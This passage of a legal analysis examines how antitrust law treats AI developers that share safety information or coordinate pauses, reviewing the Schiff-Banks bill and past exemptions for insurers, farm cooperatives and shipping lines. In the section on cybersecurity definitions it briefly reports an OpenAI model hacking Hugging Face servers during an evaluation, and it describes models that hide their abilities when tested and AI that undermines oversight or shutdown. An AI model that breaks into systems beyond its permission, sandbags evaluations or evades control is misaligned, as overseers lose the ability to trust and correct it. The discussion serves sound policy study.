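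Lehane's remark helps both sides of the argument about a statute. It suggests that fear of antitrust law did not stop three leading developers from talking, but it also gave the plaintiffs more than parallel announcements to cite in their complaint. The plaintiffs say the companies showed they knew the legal risk by requesting a waiver, and showed intent by going ahead without one. But Fortune reports that the plaintiffs also say they don't object to the companies asking for an exemption.

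Nor do the plaintiffs claim that the safety concerns are fake. After *Professional Engineers*, they hardly need to.

By early December no ruling had appeared in the news. The plaintiffs may well lose, not least because the harm to each subscriber will be hard to measure. But a lawyer advising on a pause will notice that the plaintiffs filed suit within a week and needed no inside information to do so.

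### What the agencies can offer

To get a business review letter from the Justice Department, a company describes the proposed conduct in writing and supplies whatever documents the Antitrust Division requests. The division can then say that it has no present intention of suing, say that it might sue, or decline to answer. It publishes the request and the reply, though a company can ask it to keep sensitive supporting material confidential. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions.

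Schnabel and Crane object that these procedures often take months, which is too slow for a researcher who has just found a dangerous flaw. The agencies could shorten them without an act of Congress. In March 2020, they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In early April, the Justice Department cleared a plan by five medical distributors to work with the government on supplies of protective equipment. In July, it cleared six drug companies to exchange information about their capacity to make antibody treatments, on the understanding that they would not discuss prices.

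A seven-day procedure for AI would suit joint testing quite well, because companies plan tests in advance and can describe them precisely. It would suit urgent warnings less well, even at that speed. A favorable letter is also not permanent. In 2020 the department publicly revised one it had given the IEEE, an engineering standards body, five years earlier.

With general guidelines, companies don't have to ask the agencies about each agreement. The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors had two safety zones. One covered groups with no more than 20 percent of the market, and the other covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. Several leading AI developers acting together would probably have exceeded the first limit and might have failed the second test. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se. When the agencies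 withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, companies therefore lost some general reassurance about sharing and research, but no protection for a coordinated pause.

In 2026, the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. RAND, the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those who urged them to address AI security. Felstead suggests that new guidelines could explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. The agencies had apparently not issued any by mid-November, when antitrust specialists were still asking for them.

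Congress could also mandate a pause directly by ordering every developer to stop work on a model that crossed a defined threshold. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, since there would be no agreement to challenge, but also the least likely in the near term. Congress would have to choose the thresholds, and someone would have to enforce them. A duty to pause also wouldn't protect companies that wanted to share warnings.

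| Measure | Federal agencies | Private plaintiffs | State attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department is unlikely to sue over the conduct described, but can change its mind | Can still sue for treble damages | Can still sue under federal or state law |
| Guidelines | Unlikely to sue over conduct that fits, but can withdraw them | Can still sue, though a judge may find the guidelines persuasive | Can still sue under federal or state law |
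| Federal duty to pause | Have no agreement to challenge if companies only obey | Have no agreement to challenge if companies only obey | Cannot use state law to punish what federal law requires |
| Federal exemption | Cannot sue over covered conduct, unless the statute allows it | Cannot sue under federal antitrust law over covered conduct | Can still use state law unless Congress overrides it |

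### What happened with cybersecurity

Supporters of an AI statute often point to cybersecurity, where the government tried guidance first. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that some companies hesitated to share threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. Twenty months later Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

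Schnabel and Crane conclude that guidance had left too much uncertainty. They accept that the act may not have changed much of what antitrust law permitted, but say that it made the law far clearer. The history supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because the act also dealt with other worries about sharing, including liability for monitoring networks and the release of shared information under public records laws. Congress therefore had reasons to pass it even if the antitrust guidance was working.

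Official audits don't show whether sharing then rose because of the exemption. In 2019 the inspectors general of seven federal agencies found that sharing had improved over the previous two years. But in 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large federal contributor had stopped sending them. The antitrust exemption was in force throughout, so it can't explain both the rise and the fall. The audits also mainly cover sharing that involves the government, while the exemption protects sharing between private companies, much of which no auditor counts.

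A drafter who wants better evidence this time could record how much developers share before the law takes effect. The Frontier Model Forum could report the number of warnings its members exchange each quarter without revealing their contents.

### Guidance or an exemption

Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 rejected a statutory exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be enough. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many there were, so the consultation is useful mainly for the reasons they gave.

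One respondent pointed to a long history of industries using safety to excuse anticompetitive standards, and wanted prompt business review letters that would set limits as well as reassure companies. Others doubted that Congress would write a sensible rule for a technology that changes so quickly. Agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Guidance also doesn't need a vote in Congress, where an exemption may lack support. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption for such powerful companies.

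Schnabel and Crane had already argued that summer that guidance would be a welcome first step but would not protect companies from private plaintiffs or claims under state law. They are plainly right, but how much this matters depends on the agreement. A subscriber would struggle to prove that they lost anything because two developers warned each other about a jailbreak. For ordinary information sharing, clear guidance would probably remove most of the practical risk, and a statute would be a useful clarification. The case for a statute is stronger for joint action against distillation, because a company that loses its account has a more obvious injury and a reason to sue.

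Joint testing is probably the type of agreement that least needs a statute. Companies have time to get a letter from the antitrust agencies, can use an outside tester as an intermediary, and have already tested each other's models without an exemption. If they still refuse to exchange unreleased models after the agencies have cleared a careful plan, antitrust law is probably not the main reason.

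Guidance is weakest for coordinated delay, which is what the Chamber asked about. One respondent preferred guidance partly because *Professional Engineers* may bar courts and agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for safety. But if it does, agencies can't authorize that exchange by publishing guidelines. They can only promise not to sue, which doesn't affect the subscribers' claims in *Buist*.

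A statute on delay would therefore probably legalize some agreements that courts would now condemn, as well as reassure companies about conduct that is already legal. So its sponsors need to show that some delays are worth the loss of competition and that developers won't delay on their own. If Congress is confident that it can define those delays, it could require them. An exemption makes more sense where the danger is hard to specify in advance and developers are likely to see it first.

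## What earlier industry exemptions did

By 2007 federal law contained more than thirty antitrust exemptions, for groups as varied as farmers, shipping lines and soft-drink bottlers, according to the Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Report and Recommendations*. Congress had created the bipartisan commission to review antitrust law as a whole. None of the exempted groups was trying to prevent a catastrophe, and the largest exemptions are far broader than the Schiff-Banks bill. But several have been in force for most of a century, so there is a long record of how courts read the wording, whether officials used the powers Congress gave them, and how hard it was to repeal an exemption once an industry relied on it.

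### Insurance

From 1890 to 1944, insurers could largely ignore the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court had held in *Paul v. Virginia* (1868) that issuing an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, so most people assumed that only the states could regulate insurance. Fire insurers pooled their loss records and set rates together. Many states encouraged this, because an insurer that charges too little may not be able to pay claims after a large fire.

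The arrangement ended with *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944). The Justice Department had prosecuted an association of nearly 200 fire insurers in six southern states for fixing rates and boycotting companies that stayed out. The Supreme Court held that insurance was interstate commerce after all, so the Sherman Act applied. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Health Insurance Industry Antitrust Enforcement Act of 2009* (2009), a report on a later reform bill, insurers feared they could no longer set rates jointly, while some stopped obeying state licensing rules and paying state insurance taxes, which made states fear for their revenue.

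Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act nine months after the ruling. Both chambers had approved a bill that only suspended the antitrust laws for two to three years. The conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions, then added a phrase under which the antitrust laws would apply to insurance after the suspension only to the extent that state law did not regulate it. Senator Claude Pepper of Florida protested that a state could now preserve the exemption with "some mild form of legislation", but he couldn't persuade the Senate to send the bill back. The suspension ended in 1948, but the exemption still covers most kinds of insurance.

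The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers' conduct from federal antitrust law only if the conduct is part of the "business of insurance", is regulated by state law, and does not involve a boycott, coercion or intimidation.

The condition about state law turned out to be weak. The Government Accountability Office's legal opinion *Legal Principles Defining the Scope of the Federal Antitrust Exemption for Insurance* (2005) explains that a general state statute on insurers' conduct can satisfy it. The quality of the state's rules doesn't matter, nor does how well the state enforces them. If a state insurance commissioner has the power to reject a rate that five insurers set together but never reviews it, the insurers could still be exempt. In 1974 a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed a claim that title insurers had used a rating bureau to inflate the closing fees that home sellers paid,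 so no federal jury decided whether the insurers had fixed prices.

Courts were stricter about the "business of insurance". Under the test the Supreme Court settled in *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), they ask whether a practice spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether only insurance companies take part. No single answer is decisive. If several car insurers agree on what to charge young drivers, the agreement probably passes. If they also agree with glass companies on the price of a new windshield, the second agreement fails, as the pharmacy contracts did in *Royal Drug*. The narrower reading therefore removed protection from many side deals but kept it for joint rates, where policyholders had the most to lose.

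The meaning of "boycott" took even longer to settle. In *St. Paul Fire & Marine v. Barry* (1978), the Court gave the word the same broad meaning it has elsewhere in antitrust law. It narrowed that meaning in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs alleged that American insurers had conspired with London reinsurers, who insure the insurers, to force competitors to offer businesses less generous liability policies. The Court held that reinsurers are not boycotting when they jointly refuse to cover a policy because they dislike its terms, but they are if they also withhold unrelated business to get those terms changed. The plaintiffs had alleged some threats of that kind, so their case survived. If drafters use the word "boycott" in an AI statute, courts might give it this narrower meaning.

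### Whether the insurance exemption raised premiums

Official estimates suggest that the exemption now has little effect on prices, at least for health insurance. In 2009 and 2017, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills, examined proposals to end the exemption for health insurers. The later estimate appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act of 2017* (2017). Both times, CBO said that ending the exemption might lower premiums slightly by reducing collusion and raise them slightly by increasing litigation. State laws already banned price fixing, so CBO didn't expect a federal ban to stop much of it.

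These are CBO forecasts based on information from enforcement agencies, insurance regulators and others. Nobody compared premiums with and without the exemption, which would be difficult because the exemption has applied in every state since 1945. GAO's *Ultimate Effects of McCarran-Ferguson Federal Antitrust Exemption on Insurer Activity are Unclear* reached the conclusion in its title. In 1992 the Cato Institute's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* called collusion among insurers an "unproven assertion" and blamed rising premiums on the cost of lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service (2010) noted that insurers had also given up some of the more worrying practices, such as publishing mandatory advisory rates, because of antitrust concerns.

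The defenders' best argument is that small insurers depend on pooled data. An insurer sells a policy before it knows what the policy will cost, and a company with a few hundred customers has too few claims to estimate that cost well. It can, however, buy estimates based on the whole industry's losses. According to NAMIC, an insurance trade group, companies that sold less than $5 million of insurance in a given state held less than 1 percent of California's homeowners market in 2006 but 37 percent of South Dakota's. If those companies lost access to pooled data and closed, customers in South Dakota would have noticeably less choice.

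The figures show how many customers small insurers have, though, not how many of those insurers would close. The Antitrust Modernization Commission thought courts would judge data pooling under the rule of reason, so insurers would run no greater risk than other companies that share data. Joint forecasts are riskier because agreeing on next year's costs brings insurers much closer to agreeing on next year's prices. Insurance Journal's *Report to Congress* (2005) summarizes GAO's view that without the exemption insurers could probably still pool records of past claims but could not jointly project future costs.

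CBO's estimates also weaken the defenders' case for the exemption, because health insurers can't have needed it very much if removing it would barely affect their costs.

The U.S. Congress' *Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act of 2020* (2020) became law on 13 January 2021 and restored the antitrust laws for health and dental insurance. It still protects a short list of joint activities: collecting data on past losses, adjusting those data for claims still being settled, doing actuarial work that does not restrain trade, and writing standard policy forms that no insurer has to use. Supporters of reform had wanted roughly this for decades. A presidential commission recommended in 1979 that Congress repeal the insurance exemption while confirming that insurers could share loss data. In 2009 the House Judiciary Committee approved a similar bill for health and malpractice insurers. The full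 House passed a version by 406 votes to 19 the next year, but the Senate did not act on it. Despite this broad House support, reform came more than forty years after the commission's recommendation, and car, home and life insurers are still exempt.

### Farm cooperatives

Farmers in the early twentieth century often sold perishable crops to a handful of large buyers and had little bargaining power unless they sold together. But farmers who agreed on a price risked prosecution under the Sherman Act. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets "persons engaged in the production of agricultural products" form associations for "processing, preparing for market, handling, and marketing" what they grow. An association must operate for its members' mutual benefit and can't handle more produce from outsiders than from members. It must also either give each member one vote or limit its dividends to 8 percent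 a year.

Courts have been strict about who counts as a farmer. In *Case-Swayne v. Sunkist Growers* (1967), the Supreme Court denied protection to the citrus cooperative Sunkist because some members were packing houses that grew no fruit. In *National Broiler Marketing Association v. United States* (1978), it denied protection to an association of chicken companies because some owned no breeding flocks, hatcheries or farms for raising the birds. An association can therefore lose its exemption because of a few ineligible members. Similarly, if an AI statute protected only agreements among developers, an agreement could lose protection if a chipmaker or an investor joined it.

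Congress was less strict about prices. It told the Secretary of Agriculture to act against any association that used its market power to raise prices "unduly", but set no limit on what cooperatives could charge. The Secretary can hold a hearing and order the association to stop. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, nobody asked the department to investigate such a case until 1969, 47 years after the law passed. No Secretary appears ever to have issued an order, probably in part because the department exists largely to help farmers and the act never defines how high is too high.

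#### Limits on production

The act's list of protected activities doesn't mention limiting production. A cooperative can sell its members' potatoes at an agreed price, but Mondaq's *Allegations of Conspiracy to Limit Crop Production Ripe for Analysis Under Capper-Volstead* found that after 90 years it was still unclear whether the members could also agree to plant fewer of them. Coordinated pauses in AI development raise a very similar question, because they also restrict what companies produce and not just how they sell it.

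Farmers formed the United Potato Growers of America after prices had fallen, and agreed to cut production. *The OPEC of Potatoes* (Williams, Zhao and Williams, 2017) reports that within a year the group controlled more than 60 percent of the country's fresh-potato acreage and had taken 680 million pounds of potatoes off the American and Canadian markets, and the open-market price had risen by 48.5 percent. By 2007 the group had cut acreage by 20 percent from the 2004 level.

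Prices can rise for other reasons, such as bad weather, so the study also estimated how much more buyers paid because of the limits. The estimated overcharge averaged 30 percent for fresh potatoes as a whole and 48.7 percent for Russets, according to California State University, Northridge (CSUN). Growers give a different account. Choices' *Agricultural Supply Control* describes chronic oversupply that can push prices below the cost of growing the crop, and programs meant to bring supply back into balance. Both accounts may be right, since farmers who had been losing money could have needed the higher prices that buyers paid.

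Buyers sued, and in 2011 a federal judge in Idaho, Lynn Winmill, ruled that Capper-Volstead doesn't protect agreements to reduce acreage or restrict production. Himes, writing from the point of view of the buyers' lawyers in *I Can’t Make You Love Me If You Won’t*, explains that the exemption covers what farmers do with a crop, and the growers were acting before there was one. Winmill also gave an economic reason, in a passage quoted by the trade news site PotatoPro, calling a farmer's freedom to produce more when prices are high "a quintessential safeguard against Capper-Volstead abuse". If a cooperative charges too much, its members will want to plant more, and the extra potatoes will bring the price down unless an agreement on acreage prevents the planting.

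The ruling is persuasive but not definitive. Robins Kaplan's *Cooperative Production Limits* calls it preliminary, and the growers settled in 2015, before trial. Dairy cooperatives that had paid farmers to send whole herds to slaughter also settled.

The egg industry's cases did go to trial, with mixed results. United Egg Producers, an industry cooperative, had adopted standards that gave each hen more cage space, which also meant fewer hens. It presented the standards as an animal welfare measure. Kraft and other food manufacturers claimed that the standards, early slaughter, and exports meant to shrink the domestic supply were all part of a conspiracy to raise prices. The judge applied the rule of reason to each alleged restraint, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2023). The jury found for the manufacturers, deciding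 that the conspiracy had injured them from October 2004 to December 2008 but not from 2009 to 2012, according to Just Food. It then awarded $17.7 million, as CBS News' *Egg suppliers ordered to pay $17.7 million by federal jury* reported, which comes to about $53 million once tripled. The producers denied wrongdoing, and one of them called the award modest compared with what the plaintiffs had sought.

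Five years earlier, a jury in Philadelphia had heard other buyers' claims about much the same conduct. It found an agreement to reduce supply but decided that this was not an unreasonable restraint of trade, so the producers won. Developers who agreed to a pause and then relied on the rule of reason would face similar uncertainty about the verdict, with a far larger market at stake.

The farm cases also suggest that a delay clause needs the most care in replacing competition as a check on abuse. Developers who only share information about jailbreaks can still release a better model whenever they like, and a company that delays will lose customers. A coordinated pause deliberately removes that freedom and the competitive pressure that comes with it, so a statute that protects pauses has to provide another check. Capper-Volstead relied on a cabinet official who had a vague standard and little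 reason to apply it.

### Exporters, newspapers and shipping lines

The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 exempts associations that American companies form solely to export, provided they do not harm competition in the United States. Congress thought small exporters needed to combine against foreign cartels. The act was most useful in industries where a few companies supplied most of a standard product, such as sulfur or phosphates. Associations handled roughly a fifth of American exports in the early 1930s but less than 2 percent by the end of the 1970s. In *United States v. Concentrated Phosphate Export Association* (1968), the Supreme Court refused to apply the exemption to fertilizer producers who had set prices for shipments to South Korea, because American foreign aid was paying for the shipments. The act is still in force, but only a handful of associations use it. In 1982, Congress added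 a separate system of certificates of review for exporters.

The Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970 lets two competing newspapers merge their business operations, set advertising prices together and split the profits if they keep separate newsrooms. It reversed the effect of *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), in which the Supreme Court had ruled against such an arrangement in Tucson. The act protected existing agreements in 22 cities. New agreements need the Attorney General's approval, and at least one of the newspapers must be in probable danger of failing. That condition gave struggling rivals a reason to keep losing money. In the late 1980s an administrative law judge recommended against an agreement between Detroit's two dailies, which had been undercutting each other partly in the hope of getting one, but the Attorney General approved it anyway. The agreements created local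 monopolies in newspaper advertising but preserved a second editorial voice for some years. Most ended when the weaker paper closed, as the *Tucson Citizen* did in 2009, and very few remain, though the act is still in force.

Ocean carriers have been exempt since 1916, when Congress let them set rates together through groups called conferences, on the theory that open competition would ruin them and leave shippers without regular service. They file their agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission, which can ask a court to block one. In 1998 Congress allowed carriers to negotiate individual rates, and the use of conference rates fell sharply. The Antitrust Modernization Commission cites a survey that found freight rates fell most steeply, and service improved, as conferences lost power. The European Union ended its own exemption for conferences in 2008. Carriers still cooperate through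 alliances that share ships, and by 2022 three alliances controlled about 80 percent of the world's container capacity. Defenders of the alliances can cite the maritime commission's inquiry into the very high rates during the pandemic, which attributed them to a surge in demand, not collusion. Congress gave the maritime commission stronger powers in 2022 but kept the exemption.

### What went wrong

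Overly broad exemptions did the most damage in insurance. Small insurers had a good case for pooling data on past losses, but Congress exempted the whole line of business, which also let insurers set rates jointly. The 2021 reform shows that Congress could have exempted a short list of useful practices instead. The shipping exemption is also broad. It covers rate fixing, though carriers now defend it mainly as a way to share equipment at crowded ports.

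In farming, the larger failure was in supervision. The 1922 exemption gave the Agriculture Secretary power over prices but no duty to use it, and the farmers who benefited were the department's main constituency. The federal exemption for state-regulated insurance had a related defect, because it applied even if the state regulator did nothing. An AI statute could repeat either mistake if it named an official to receive notices but didn't require that official to read them.

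The insurance exemption's other errors were harder to fix because it was permanent. In 2009, even the House Judiciary Committee Republicans who opposed reform said that no industry should be able to fix prices, and argued that state law already prevented health insurers from doing so. Congress still took more than a decade to act. If the original suspension of antitrust law had simply expired in 1948, insurers would have had to persuade Congress to renew it.

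The Antitrust Modernization Commission has a plausible explanation for why exemptions persist. Suppose an exemption costs every American household a dollar a year. Few people will write to Congress about a dollar, but an industry that collects well over $100 million a year from the exemption can afford good lobbyists.

Some exemptions have supporters outside the industries they benefit. *Exemptions and Immunities* (2018), from the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, called for Congress to end the insurance exemption but keep and strengthen the Capper-Volstead exemption for farmers. The difference is that small farmers need to combine to gain bargaining power against large buyers. Frontier developers can't make this argument, since they are among the largest companies in their market and many of their customers are individuals.

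### The commission's test for new exemptions

The commission held hearings on the exemptions for insurance, shipping and export certificates, and heard "no compelling justification" for any of them. Two members dissented on export certificates. One thought they gave small exporters worthwhile certainty, and the other saw no evidence that the certificates had harmed competition.

The commission recommended that Congress grant exemptions rarely and ask three questions before it does:

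- Could the conduct actually violate antitrust law?
- How much would the exemption hurt consumers?
- Does a specific goal of society outweigh the benefits of competition?

The industry should have to supply the evidence and show that the exemption is the least restrictive way to reach the goal. If Congress is satisfied, the commission recommends that it exempt as little conduct as possible, consider limiting damages instead of granting full immunity, and set an expiry date. The Federal Trade Commission would report on the exemption's effects before any renewal, and courts would read the exemption narrowly.

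These recommendations cover breadth and permanence well but supervision less fully. The commission insisted on active supervision when a state replaces competition with its own rules, but didn't recommend it for exemptions that Congress grants. Given the experience with farm prices, a drafter should probably add active supervision to the safe harbor.

The information-sharing half of the Schiff-Banks bill attracted most of the bill's supporters, but on the first question it has a weaker claim to an exemption than the delay clause, because most of that sharing is probably legal already. The case for exempting the delay clause still depends on the answers to the questions about consumers and less restrictive alternatives.

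Supporters of the information-sharing half usually answer that companies need certainty. The commission rejected that argument, saying that hundreds of thousands of American businesses manage antitrust risk every day and no industry deserves special relief from it. This is convincing for shipping lines, because a carrier saves money by sharing port equipment and so has a reason to pay for legal advice and accept a small risk of a lawsuit. It is less convincing for a developer that warns a competitor about a dangerous flaw. Most of the benefit goes to the competitor and the public, so even a small legal risk may be enough to stop the warning.

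## Defining which agreements the law covers

The Antitrust Modernization Commission advised exempting as little conduct as possible. A statute can define the exempt conduct by the risks that companies may address together, the actions they may take together, or the purpose they must have.

A statute could define the agreements it covers by the risk they address, the conduct they involve, or their purpose. Suppose two developers discover that the same jailbreak makes both their models explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. They share information about it, then agree to hold back their next models until they have a fix. A statute covering biological risks would protect both the exchange and the delay, while one covering exchanges of information would protect only the exchange. A statute covering anything done for safety would protect both, if the developers could later prove their motives.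 If the jailbreak instead produced sexual images of children, the statute on biological risks would protect neither, but the other two would apply as before.

A law that lists the covered risks leaves out dangers that Congress didn't foresee, and one that lists the permitted conduct leaves out some useful responses. A purpose test avoids both gaps but gives companies the least certainty, because their lawyers can't know whether a jury will believe the companies' stated purpose. Any cartel can also claim a good purpose. Most exemptions combine these limits and require an agreement to satisfy all of them.

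### The 2015 exemption, phrase by phrase

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 uses all three limits. Its antitrust exemption is one long sentence in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, followed by a short paragraph on when it applies.

The sentence protects "2 or more private entities". Under the U.S. Code definition, these include companies, nonprofits and individuals but not foreign powers, so the Frontier Model Forum could take part in an exchange but a foreign government could not. The exemption also covers state antitrust laws, to the extent they are consistent with federal antitrust law.

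These entities may "exchange or provide" a cyber threat indicator, a defensive measure, or assistance in preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat. An indicator is information that describes or identifies an attack or a weakness, such as a way past a security control. A defensive measure is a technique for detecting or stopping an attack, as long as it doesn't seriously harm anyone else's system. The word "provide" covers a warning even if the sender gets nothing back.

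The companies must also act "for cybersecurity purposes", which means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability.

Suppose a bank finds that thieves are stealing passwords with fake invoices. Under the exemption, it can send a rival bank the address of the thieves' server and lend an engineer to help clean up. The exemption doesn't cover an agreement between the two banks to open no new online accounts for a month, because that goes beyond sharing information or helping each other.

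A separate clause on prohibited conduct limits the whole act (U.S. Code, 2023). Nothing in the act permits price fixing, dividing a market between competitors, monopolizing or trying to monopolize, boycotts, or exchanges of information about prices, costs, customer lists or "future competitive planning". The clause leaves this conduct under ordinary antitrust law rather than creating new offenses, so a court might still find a particular exchange of cost information reasonable.

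The words about competitive planning would be awkward for AI developers. A warning that an unreleased model is good at writing malware reveals something about its developer's plans, and including the launch date would reveal more. A careful sender would leave the date out, but the recipient might need it to judge how urgent the problem is.

### Where the cybersecurity definitions stop

The act's definitions all concern harm to computers and data. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information.

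Biological misuse doesn't fit this well. If a customer asks a model how to make a pathogen more contagious and the model answers, its computers are working normally, nobody has stolen any data, and the potential victims are people. A jailbreak fits better, because an indicator can describe "a method of defeating a security control". But the act defines a security control as something that protects a system and its information, and a filter that refuses questions about pathogens mainly protects the public. A developer could argue that tricking the filter damages the model's integrity, and a court might agree, but few lawyers would want to rely on that argument.

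The act partly covers loss of control. According to Just Security, an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face's servers during an evaluation. That was an intrusion into someone's computers, and the definition doesn't require the intruder to be human, so developers could probably share the details. But a model that notices it is being tested and hides what it can do hasn't attacked any system, so a warning about it probably falls outside the act. Developers would want to hear about that behavior before a model breaks into anything.

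Distillation raises a different problem because the definition of a threat excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". A distiller who buys ordinary subscriptions and asks millions of questions might argue that it has done nothing more. Stolen identities or payment cards would make the exemption easier to claim.

Schnabel and Crane conclude that the act does not cover current AI risks. This goes slightly too far, since stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) is an ordinary data breach, which the act covers. But a company would have to separate the covered and uncovered parts of each warning before sending it, and the extra legal work could discourage sharing.

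### The six risks in the Schiff-Banks bill

The Schiff-Banks bill keeps the 2015 act's structure but replaces threats to computer systems with six AI risks. The U.S. Senate text defines a covered risk as "the potential" for AI to cause one of the listed outcomes, so companies don't have to show that the outcome is likely unless the listed item requires it. The bill also has no threshold for computing power or company size, which helps startups but leaves the list of risks as the main limit on which agreements the law covers.

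The thresholds for covered risks are uneven. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if a significant impact on security, health or safety is reasonably likely. The weapons item requires only that AI could "substantially facilitate" developing or deploying a weapon, and it includes offensive cyber weapons without defining them. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could qualify, and the leading models are all getting good at this, so a frontier developer will usually be able to point to at least one covered risk.

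The item on oversight fills a gap in the 2015 act, which doesn't cover a model that hides its abilities. It covers AI that substantially reduces the ability of developers, auditors, government agencies and others to evaluate, monitor, control or shut it down. It doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, which is sensible because companies want to fix such a model before it does harm. But the wording might also reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer can't disable the copies once it has released the weights. Companies that sell access to closed models could cite this item to justify an agreement not to release weights, which would also protect them from some low-priced competition. A court might answer that the release, rather than the AI, reduced the developer's control. A drafter could settle the question by requiring the loss of control to result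 from the model's own behavior.

Self-improving AI is covered only if it creates a substantial risk of another listed outcome. Reduced oversight is one of those outcomes, so developers could justify an agreement to restrict self-improvement research by arguing that they would no longer understand the results, without having to predict a specific disaster.

The provisions on foreign copying are narrower, covering only China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and entities that those countries own, control or direct. If a private Chinese company distills a model, American developers would have to show that the state controls or directs the company, or that the copying creates a substantial risk of one of the other outcomes. A startup in Ohio that distills a rival's model does not create a covered risk merely by copying it. That limit is valuable because without it, the largest developers could jointly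 pursue any small competitor they accused of distillation.

### The two protected kinds of conduct

The bill's information clause protects companies that provide or exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a developer could let a rival test an unreleased model, lend researchers to the rival or share computing power for the tests. The recipient must use what it receives for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. The Law Reform Institute's May 2025 draft, which Felstead reproduces and thinks has considerable merit, protected only this kind of conduct.

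The delay clause protects agreements to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Limits on testing can improve safety because some tests are dangerous in themselves, such as letting a model try out new malware on computers connected to the internet. The word "use" is more significant because it could extend the clause to a joint refusal to serve a customer, which the information clause does not protect. For example, if three developers agree to close the accounts of a suspected distiller, they are limiting its use of their models.

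Both clauses apply to "non-Federal entities", another definition borrowed from the 2015 act. The term covers companies, universities, nonprofits and state governments, so an agreement would keep its protection if a chipmaker or an auditor joined. Sunkist, by contrast, lost its protection when packing houses joined the farmers. Foreign governments and organizations they direct and control don't qualify, but other foreign companies do, so a private Chinese developer could apparently join a pause.

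Neither clause fully covers an agreement to set a common safety standard. Companies could share the information needed to write the standard, and the delay clause might protect a promise not to release a model that failed it. But the delay clause wouldn't cover a promise to publish a safety report for every model or to use only certified auditors, because these promises don't limit anything on the clause's list.

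### The ban that does not apply to delays

The bill's list of prohibited conduct is much like the one in the 2015 act, with two differences. It omits customer lists and future competitive planning, probably because evidence about distillation identifies customers and warnings about new models reveal plans. The list also limits only the information clause. The bill expressly bars using information sharing to justify price fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of prices and costs, but it has no such list for agreements to delay.

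The sponsors may have had a good reason to leave the delay clause without a list of banned conduct. An agreement to withhold a model restricts output, and an opponent could call it a boycott of the customers who wanted the model, so a broad ban on such conduct might have canceled the clause. But when Congress puts a limit in one clause and omits it from the next, courts usually presume that it did so on purpose. Defendants would cite that presumption, and plaintiffs would cite the rule that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

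The omission doesn't legalize ordinary price fixing. Suppose three developers agree to delay their models by three months and to charge $40 a month at launch. The agreement on price neither delays nor limits any AI, so the clause doesn't cover it.

Agreements to divide a market are harder to exclude. One developer might promise to stop building models for biology while another promises to stop building models for cybersecurity, on the theory that dangerous research is safer with fewer teams doing it. Each promise limits development, as the clause requires, and leaves the other company with one fewer competitor. Only the bill's "exclusive purpose" requirement could exclude this agreement, and it might not if the companies sincerely believe their theory.

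Boycotts are harder still, because the bill's supporters want some of them. To slow distillation, developers might jointly limit a first release to trusted partners. They would then have to agree on who counts as trusted, and therefore on whom to refuse. They could use that agreement to refuse a front company for a foreign military, but also to refuse a startup that competes with them.

A drafter could fix most of this with a separate list for the delay clause. It should rule out price agreements and exchanges of price information, because no pause depends on them. It should also require every party to accept the same limit, which would prevent the trade between biology and cybersecurity. Joint refusals to serve a customer could remain legal if the companies applied the same written security criteria to competitors and other customers. The 2015 act's words on competitive planning would not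 work here, because companies can't agree to delay their models without discussing their plans.

### What the bill leaves out

The list of covered risks leaves out many harms that people associate with AI, such as hiring models that reject older applicants, chatbots that encourage teenagers to self-harm, and job losses.

An agreement outside the exemption can still be legal. If two developers compared ways to block abusive images of children, a court would still apply the rule of reason, and the developers would probably win. The 2015 act provides that it does not limit "otherwise lawful disclosures" of information. The Schiff-Banks bill has no equivalent, so a plaintiff could argue that by protecting some safety exchanges Congress meant to cast doubt on the rest. The bill should rule out that argument by adding a sentence saying that an agreement is not illegal merely because it falls outside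 the exemption.

The bill uses one list of risks for both the information clause and the delay clause, but a drafter could use a long list for information and a short one for delays, limited to dangers that a single company can't contain by acting alone. Adding child safety to the information list would do little harm, because companies that share such findings still compete. Adding it to the delay list would give developers another reason to hold back products together, although each of them can fix or withdraw an unsafe chatbot by itself. Labor effects are a worse fit for the delay list, since almost any useful model threatens somebody's job.

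### The coordinated pause

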